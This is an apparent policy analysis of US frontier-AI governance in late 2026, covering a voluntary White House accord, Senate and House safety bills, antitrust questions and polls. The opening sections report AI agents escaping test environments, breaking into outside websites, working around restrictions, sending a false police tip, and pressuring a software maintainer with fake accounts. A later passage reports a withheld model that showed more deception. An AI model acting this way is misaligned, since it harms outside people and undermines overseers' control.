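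Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. The fourth disclosure came in early September. Lau, Frame and colleagues add in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed further cases that month in which their models had broken into or probed outside systems. The systems in OpenAI's cases included American and Australian government websites. Meta had reported a testing incident in August.

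In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further incidents, in which Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

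Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar accident during its July tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports no resulting harm. It also reports that, in a replay of the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attacks, although the model often said when asked separately that attacking would be harmful.

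None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and several seem to have done little or no damage. But the organisation that ran the agent usually made that assessment itself, often long after the event. California's SB 53 might not have brought the cases to light, because it defines incidents narrowly. The companies deserve some credit for what they disclosed, but outsiders still can't tell how many incidents the companies missed or kept to themselves.

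### What the six companies signed

Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier in September. On September 29, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that "super intelligence" is only Trump's preferred name for AI.

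The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. According to Mascellino, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developer intended. They apply during training as well as deployment, and cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
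2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

Mascellino adds that the signatories promised to meet regularly to work out shared safety standards. The accord's wording is fairly soft. In the Reuters report *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, Singh (2026) writes that the document "urged" or "asked" companies to adopt the layers, although the signatories committed to the steps whether or not they become law.

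Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to. OpenAI's safety policy, for example, already gave a board committee oversight of decisions about dangerous models. The external auditor is a larger change for Anthropic, whose policy requires an outside review only in limited circumstances.

The accord is narrower than the 2023 White House commitments but stronger on outside checking.

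| | Commitments of 2023 | Accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 by July 2024 | Six |
| Scope | Eight promises, from model security to research on bias | Controls on frontier models, including during training |
| Precision | Some specific risks to test for, such as self-replication, but no deadlines | Four layers of control, but no thresholds or named tests |
| Outside checking | Some outside red-teaming, but nobody to check compliance | An external auditor or evaluator for each company |
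| Publication | Public reports on what models can and can't do | Reports to the company's own board |
| Penalty | None | None |

All six signatories except xAI had also signed in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

The accord covers models in training, which is an improvement on the June testing scheme, which required no review at that stage. But outsiders will find the accord harder to check than the 2023 promises, which Wang and colleagues could score because companies had published a good deal about their models. Under the accord, outsiders might be able to confirm that a company has an auditor and a committee, but the auditor's findings can stay private. Civil-rights groups gain very little, since the four layers don't mention discrimination.

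### Who decides what the controls are

Tom Wheeler, the former communications regulator who had found the White House's March framework empty, sees a similar weakness in the accord. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The external audit doesn't solve this problem, because the auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer logs everything its agents do on the internet, and an employee reads the logs every Friday. The company would pass the audit if the logs were complete and the employee read them on schedule. But an agent that broke into a hospital's network on a Monday could go unnoticed until Friday. A regulator could set a time limit for detecting break-ins, whereas the accord leaves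 the companies to decide at their meetings whether to agree on one.

Banks arrange their controls in much the same way, with an internal team checking the people who take the risks, an outside auditor, and a committee of directors. But a bank's auditor works to accounting standards the bank didn't write, and a government supervisor can step in if the directors are too lenient. Directors' independence also varies by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee the company's AI.

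Other critics objected to self-regulation itself. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the hacking incidents and expected the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the risks, because the harm from developers' unsafe decisions falls on the public. Economists call such harm an externality, and nothing in the accord makes developers pay for it.

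The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), written before the accord, is more willing to accept soft law as a temporary measure, but warns that treating it as permanent could bring "a decade of voluntary commitments" without enforceable accountability. The accord came more than three years after the first White House commitments and, like them, included no penalty.

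### The case for the accord

The signatories defended the accord as a beginning. "This isn't the only thing we will ever do," Zuckerberg told reporters (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation, since making AI safer also takes new technology. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at Jia's university, similarly thought companies needed room to innovate in safety and security as well as in their models' capabilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

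Calling the accord a first step is a good defence if someone intends to take further steps, and the accord does allow that its measures may one day belong in law. But on the day of the signing, Trump promised not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President J.D. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was also at the White House, said that technological progress had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete, and that consensus was "elusive".

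Trump's defence was that the models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily, so companies have to police themselves. When people misused AI, he expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to "nab" them. The first part of his argument undermines the accord, because an auditor who can't understand the models can't say much about whether the controls on them work. The second part deals with criminals but does much less about an agent that breaks into a computer without being told to.

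Trump also called the agreement "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection". He had political reasons to offer protection, with the midterm elections five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought that slowing AI development would be good. Brockman and his wife had also given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation makes the lack of a penalty harder to defend as a neutral judgement about what works, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI bought a lenient agreement, and Trump had opposed new AI rules anyway.

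### Evidence that companies will hold back

Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". This would have been hard to believe three weeks earlier, in early September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Events later that month gave more support to Trump's claim.

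Within days, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, from which they could learn far more than from a yearly audit. Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment.

On 25 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Three days later it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Altman told CNBC the next day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

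OpenAI's decisions are the best evidence so far that a voluntary commitment can stop a frontier developer. In the game of care and haste, a developer does worst when it is careful and its rival hurries, but OpenAI paused even though several large rivals had not promised to. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had endorsed Amodei's essay without making similar commitments, and the accord doesn't require them to slow down.

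OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. It paused training on the day Politico reported that its agents had got into US government websites. California was already investigating the Hugging Face breach, and Lau and colleagues report that Florida wanted to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. OpenAI may well have paused out of real concern about its models, but it also had plenty to lose by carrying on. The pause fits Andrew King's view that self-regulation needs an outside threat, and is weaker evidence that self-regulation would work once that threat is gone.

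The New York Times reported on 29 September, the day of the accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing, preferring to keep releases on schedule. Duball adds that the warnings came months before the Hugging Face breach, and that company emails showed executives asking for faster testing. If the report is right, OpenAI's managers overruled staff who saw the danger, and managers could overrule the accord's internal team in the same way. A direct line to the board would help if the team can use it without a manager's permission and the directors are willing to delay a product.

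### When slowing down together may be illegal

The pledges also led four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini to file a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. The subscribers alleged that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own and explain publicly why, but competitors may not agree to restrict what they sell. The subscribers will therefore need to show an agreement. Altman's same-day promise to match Amodei's helps them a little, but companies often copy a rival's announcement without any deal, and courts require more than similar behaviour. The claims against Google and SpaceX look weaker still if they rest on Hassabis's and Musk's praise for the essay.

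If there was an agreement, good intentions might not make it lawful. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A president's signature does not make an agreement lawful either. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices, but the court held that informal approval gave them no immunity.

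The risk depends on what the companies agree to at the regular meetings promised in the accord. Comparing ways to detect a break-in should be fairly safe, but an agreement on how fast to train new models would be much closer to what the subscribers allege. A pact with penalties for cheating, like the one Han and colleagues propose, would be riskier still.

Even a small legal risk could discourage cooperation. In the game of care and haste, each developer gains only 5 when both are careful instead of hasty, so an expected antitrust cost above 5 would wipe out the gain. A cost of that size is more plausible because successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. Still, this risk doesn't excuse a developer for doing nothing, since it can hire an auditor, cut a test agent off from the internet or shelve an unsafe model without asking a competitor.

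### What had happened by December

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone within days to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Its members are powerful officials, but under the accord the auditors report to each company's board, not to the government.

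Anthropic introduced the most specific new control. In October, when it reported Claude's actions on real websites, it also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This directly addresses the way its models had escaped, and is a clear example of a control on access "in unintended ways". But Anthropic was responding to its own incidents and might have done the same without the accord. The suspension also makes the tests less realistic.

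OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. Shelving GPT-6.1 had delayed a new Astra model by only weeks. A short delay is consistent with a working safety test, which is meant to find problems that the developer can fix before release. But OpenAI both set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed and decided that GPT-6.2 had met it.

It is much harder to tell whether the companies have put the other layers in place. The accord doesn't require a signatory to name its auditor or publish the results, so to the public, a company that had done everything it promised could look the same as one that had done nothing. The News International reports safety advocates' complaint that "morally binding" is not the same as enforceable.

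Critics have also turned to the courts. Public Citizen's November lawsuit names five of the six signatories, all except Nvidia. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow had already filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. They accuse the company of violating California's computer-fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. The outcome of that case could matter well beyond OpenAI, because most of the incidents in 2026 involved agents doing things nobody had asked them to do.

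In its share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, and that errors, misalignment or security exploits in autonomous systems could have real-world consequences. Securities law requires companies to disclose such risks to investors and lets investors sue companies that mislead them, but the accord gives no such right to the people whose computers an agent might enter.

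## The mandatory bills of autumn 2026 beside earlier proposals

Twenty organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate on 16 September 2026, thirteen days before six companies signed the White House accord, to ask for mandatory safety rules. Senators were already negotiating an AI safety bill, and two more proposals followed within three weeks. None of the three had become law by early December.

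### The coalition's three demands

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories listed three things that they would expect of any federal law:

- The government, not the companies, sets safety standards for advanced AI, and the standards are mandatory and enforceable.
- Independent evaluators examine advanced models and the way companies develop them.
- Congress sets a minimum standard, and states stay free to add stricter rules.

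Each demand addresses a weakness in earlier measures or proposals. Under California's SB 53, a developer writes the framework it must follow. The June testing scheme was voluntary, and the House draft of the same month would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The signatories also wanted more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". That seems to include the period when only a company's employees use a model, which the June scheme did not cover.

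Besides the safety and consumer organisations, the signatories include Common Defense, which organises military veterans; Common Cause and Issue One, which work on elections and money in politics; and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning think tank. Five people also signed individually, including Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. No trade union or major civil-rights organisation signed. The letter doesn't mention liability, although the Future of Life Institute, one of the signatories, had published its strict-liability bill two months earlier.

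The third demand may leave more room for compromise than it appears to. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation would let Congress override state law on a few narrow matters, such as testing models for catastrophic risk and accrediting evaluators, if the federal rules were strong enough. Bullock (2026) took a similar view of the June House draft in *Congress Should Do Something*. He thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

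### What senators proposed

Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced two bills. The first, from July, would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* adds that violators would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. That minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a large developer could easily afford.

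The July bill defines a frontier model by what it can do. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) covers any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. This would include a cheap but dangerous model, which SB 1047 could not. But a developer may not know whether the law applies until somebody has tested the model.

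On 24 September, Warner and two other Democrats, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced a broader bill that would create an AI Safety Board and require developers to give the government access to their models 45 days before release. That is longer than the 30-day maximum in the June order, but developers could still use a model internally for weeks before the government gets access.

Five days later Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The outcome is little evidence of how many senators supported the bill, and it is reasonable to want hearings on a complicated five-day-old bill. But the committee route has not been quick. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence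 Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action on an earlier bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal since its referral to Cruz's committee, exactly a year before he blocked Warner's.

Cruz was negotiating a bill of his own with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They never published a text, but Stan relays a Reuters account based on interviews with aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

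*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

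One dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts, while Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges". A government tester can see classified information about weapons and can't lose a developer's business by reporting bad results, but private evaluators may find it easier to hire people who know how the models work.

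Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks. On 7 October she published six principles but no bill. Under these, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, would set safety standards for frontier models. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), no covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets those standards. Government and outside experts would keep testing the model.

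Cantwell's aide suggested that government specialists would test whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon, and private ones might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that developers would also have to disclose risks and report serious incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model improves itself or other models without human instruction. Cantwell left the penalties for later negotiation. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, so she had moved some way towards the coalition's position.

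In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already replaced their June draft with the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a model's development or deployment if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The act would also override new state laws, but only on matters such as outside audits and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, and credited the sponsors with narrowing the override.

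Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which makes her framework more important than it was in October. But President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

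### Old ideas that came back, and some that didn't

| Proposal | Catastrophic risk | Evaluation | Power to stop a release | Liability | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley framework, 2023 | Covered through licences for advanced models | Testing before a licence, and audits by a new body | Refusal of a licence | Lawsuits by victims | State attorneys general might share enforcement |
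| Romney and colleagues' framework, 2024 | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear misuse | Evaluation before a licence | Refusal of a licence, or limits on who gets the model | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Developer's own tests and a yearly outside audit | Ban on release at unreasonable risk, enforced in court | State could seek penalties and damages | Itself a state bill |
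| Hawley and Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Dangerous behaviour by the most powerful systems | Compulsory programme at the Department of Energy | No release unless the developer complies with the programme | Fines of at least $1 million a day | Not addressed |
| Warner's bills, July and September 2026 | Serious risks to security, the economy or public health | Government access 21 days (July) or 45 days (September) before release | Daily fines for non-compliance in the July bill | No new right to sue announced | No override announced |
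| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft, September 2026 | Duty to design against it | Disagreement over who tests | Government could block a model, subject to a court challenge | Duty of care, with consequences unclear | Override |
| Cantwell framework, October 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and self-improvement | Outside audit before release and continuous testing | No release without a successful audit | Civil or criminal penalties possible | Not among the six principles |

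Of the earlier proposals, the power to stop a release has returned most clearly. In 2023 and 2024, senators wanted a licensing system in which a developer would have needed permission for every covered model. Under the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft, a company could release its model unless the government objected. This would mean less work for officials, but they would have to notice the danger in time. The right to go to court would also give developers some of the procedural protection that Anthropic lacked in June, when it had to withdraw two models.

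SB 1047's duty of care has also returned, this time in a draft that Republican leaders helped negotiate. Its outside audit has returned as well, but with different standards. An SB 1047 auditor would have checked whether the developer had met the bill's requirements, including following a safety protocol that the developer wrote itself. Cantwell's auditor would apply standards written by NIST, and so could fail a company that had fully followed its own protocol.

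The compulsory testing programme proposed in 2025 has also survived, with supporters in both parties. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Department of Energy to use what it learned to plan permanent oversight. A 2026 draft from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, includes a section with almost the same name, "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program".

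Loss of control has become much more prominent. The 2024 framework dealt only with people misusing AI, a limit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised at the time. Cantwell's standards would have to address agents that escape from test environments, as several did in 2026.

The main Senate proposals no longer include the right of victims to sue, which was in the 2023 framework. That right now has its own draft, Trahan's CLAIM Act, which came out on the same day as Cantwell's principles, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Separating liability from testing may help each to pass, but if only a testing law passed, an injured person would still have to prove negligence. The 2024 plan to make companies that rent out computing power vet their customers seems to have disappeared too. That is a loss, because vetting could have alerted officials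 to a dangerous model before training began.

The threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations has lasted longer than it should have. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office still uses it to define a frontier model in the FRONTIER Act, two years after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that more efficient training would make the threshold outdated.

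### The case against mandatory rules

Some opponents of these bills are open to federal legislation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, his review of Cantwell's framework, Juan Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute accepts that a federal law could benefit both consumers and industry. But he says it must override state laws, because the country's experience with other digital technologies has shown that a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". After the election, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto could push Democrats towards a light-touch law that addressed the main worries without sacrificing innovation.

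A better argument for a single standard than the cost of paperwork is that one state's rules on training AI would bind the whole country. An article in Lawfare makes this argument by comparing AI with pork. When California set welfare rules for pork sold in the state, farmers elsewhere could in theory have raised some pigs to meet those rules and the rest as before. A developer can't easily train one model for California and another for Texas. In testimony to the House in 2025, Frazier went further, arguing that matters affecting national economic and political stability belong to the federal government alone, and that states gain no right to act when Congress doesn't.

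The practical point is right, but it supports a strong national standard rather than an empty one. People in Texas also benefit if a California rule makes a model safer. The constitutional point is weaker, since states can generally legislate where Congress has not, and the Supreme Court upheld California's pork law in 2023.

Cruz has opposed AI rules for longer than most of his colleagues. In late 2024, Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reported that he objected even to bills that industry supported, including one to authorise the government's AI Safety Institute, because he saw them as an extension of the Biden administration's approach. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) describes his Sandbox Act, which would allow experiments with looser rules for AI. By September 2026 he was negotiating over a power to block unsafe models, a large change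 from his opposition to authorising the institute. He still insisted that a federal standard address what he called the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws.

Opponents of regulation most often argue that if American developers have to wait for officials and Chinese ones don't, the United States could lose its lead and with it any influence over how safe the technology is. Warner disagreed in the PBS News interview *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race* (2026). He has a good case for his own September bill, because its review delays each release by at most 45 days. The delays don't accumulate, since a company can train its next model in the meantime. If American companies were six months ahead, the review would shorten their lead by about a quarter in released products, and by less in the models they use internally.

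A power to halt development could set developers back much further, since it would stop work on later models too. Warner's July bill has a different problem, because giving the NSA a model's weights creates another copy for Chinese spies to steal. The game of care and haste also applies between countries. An American law that makes every American developer careful still can't penalise a Chinese company for haste in China. Cantwell's sixth principle calls for American-led international standards, which would help if China adopted them, but she has not explained how to bring that about.

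Another objection is that the largest companies will end up controlling their regulator. They employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and they can afford compliance staff that a start-up can't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal framework gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the thresholds, the methods of measurement or who would do the assessing. If Congress followed the blueprint, companies could escape state law well before anyone was ready to enforce the federal law.

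Anthropic also affected the Senate negotiations. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close* relays a Punchbowl News report that disagreements with the company had put the senators' agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to disclose their models' risks publicly, but it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. The first position would have made the bill stronger, and the second would have made it weaker. A company that the bill would regulate was able to delay it before its text was public.

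Regulatory capture is a real risk, but it is a poor reason to prefer voluntary frameworks, where companies openly write the rules themselves. Better responses would be to publish draft bills, restrict officials from moving to the companies they regulate, and let states act if the federal regulator doesn't.

Finally, legislators may set rules before anyone knows which ones are right. In the Washington Examiner, Londono warned against rigid rules that could "smother a fast-moving technology" before people understand its benefits. He added that a government that tightens its rules with every advance will have to keep tightening them, because more powerful models will always bring new risks. The essay *Radical Optionality* proposes a compromise in which governments avoid over-regulating in the short term but build up the information, staff and legal powers they need to regulate competently later.

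This is the most persuasive objection, because the tests are still poor. Cantwell wants "measurable" standards, but NIST would face the same uncertainty that Anthropic has met in its biological tests. A law can't remove that uncertainty, but it can decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. Company safety policies usually give it to the developer, while Cantwell's framework would require the developer to satisfy an auditor first. Her provision for regular updates would partly address the risk of outdated rules. Waiting does little harm only if the warning signs come early enough to act on, and after the incidents of summer 2026 it is hard to argue that none have appeared.

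### What the polls show

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight percent said not far enough, and 21 percent said too far. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, and 9 percent chose speed.

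Gallup's question usefully mentions a tradeoff. But it combines AI safety with data security, which people may want for reasons unrelated to frontier models, and it is about keeping rules rather than creating them. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 found more worry about the companies' conduct than support for slowing development, so many people who distrust the companies are evidently less sure about that possible remedy.

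Polls on California's SB 1047 show most clearly how wording can affect support for a bill. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. In that poll, 59 percent supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that small start-ups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars for not carrying out bureaucrats' orders, and that companies might leave the state. Support in its poll was 28 percent, with 46 percent opposed.

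The chamber's description was misleading, because SB 1047 covered only models that were very expensive to train or fine-tune. The institute's description was closer to the bill's text but left out every argument against it. Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster had just told them, so neither result reliably shows what they would have thought after hearing both sides.

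The national polls are decent evidence that Americans want some AI rules and don't trust companies to write them. They are much weaker evidence of public support for any of the autumn bills, because the pollsters didn't ask about a 45-day review, a government power to block a model or an override of state law. The polls also don't measure how much people care. Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, so a senator who blocks a popular AI bill may not lose many votes.
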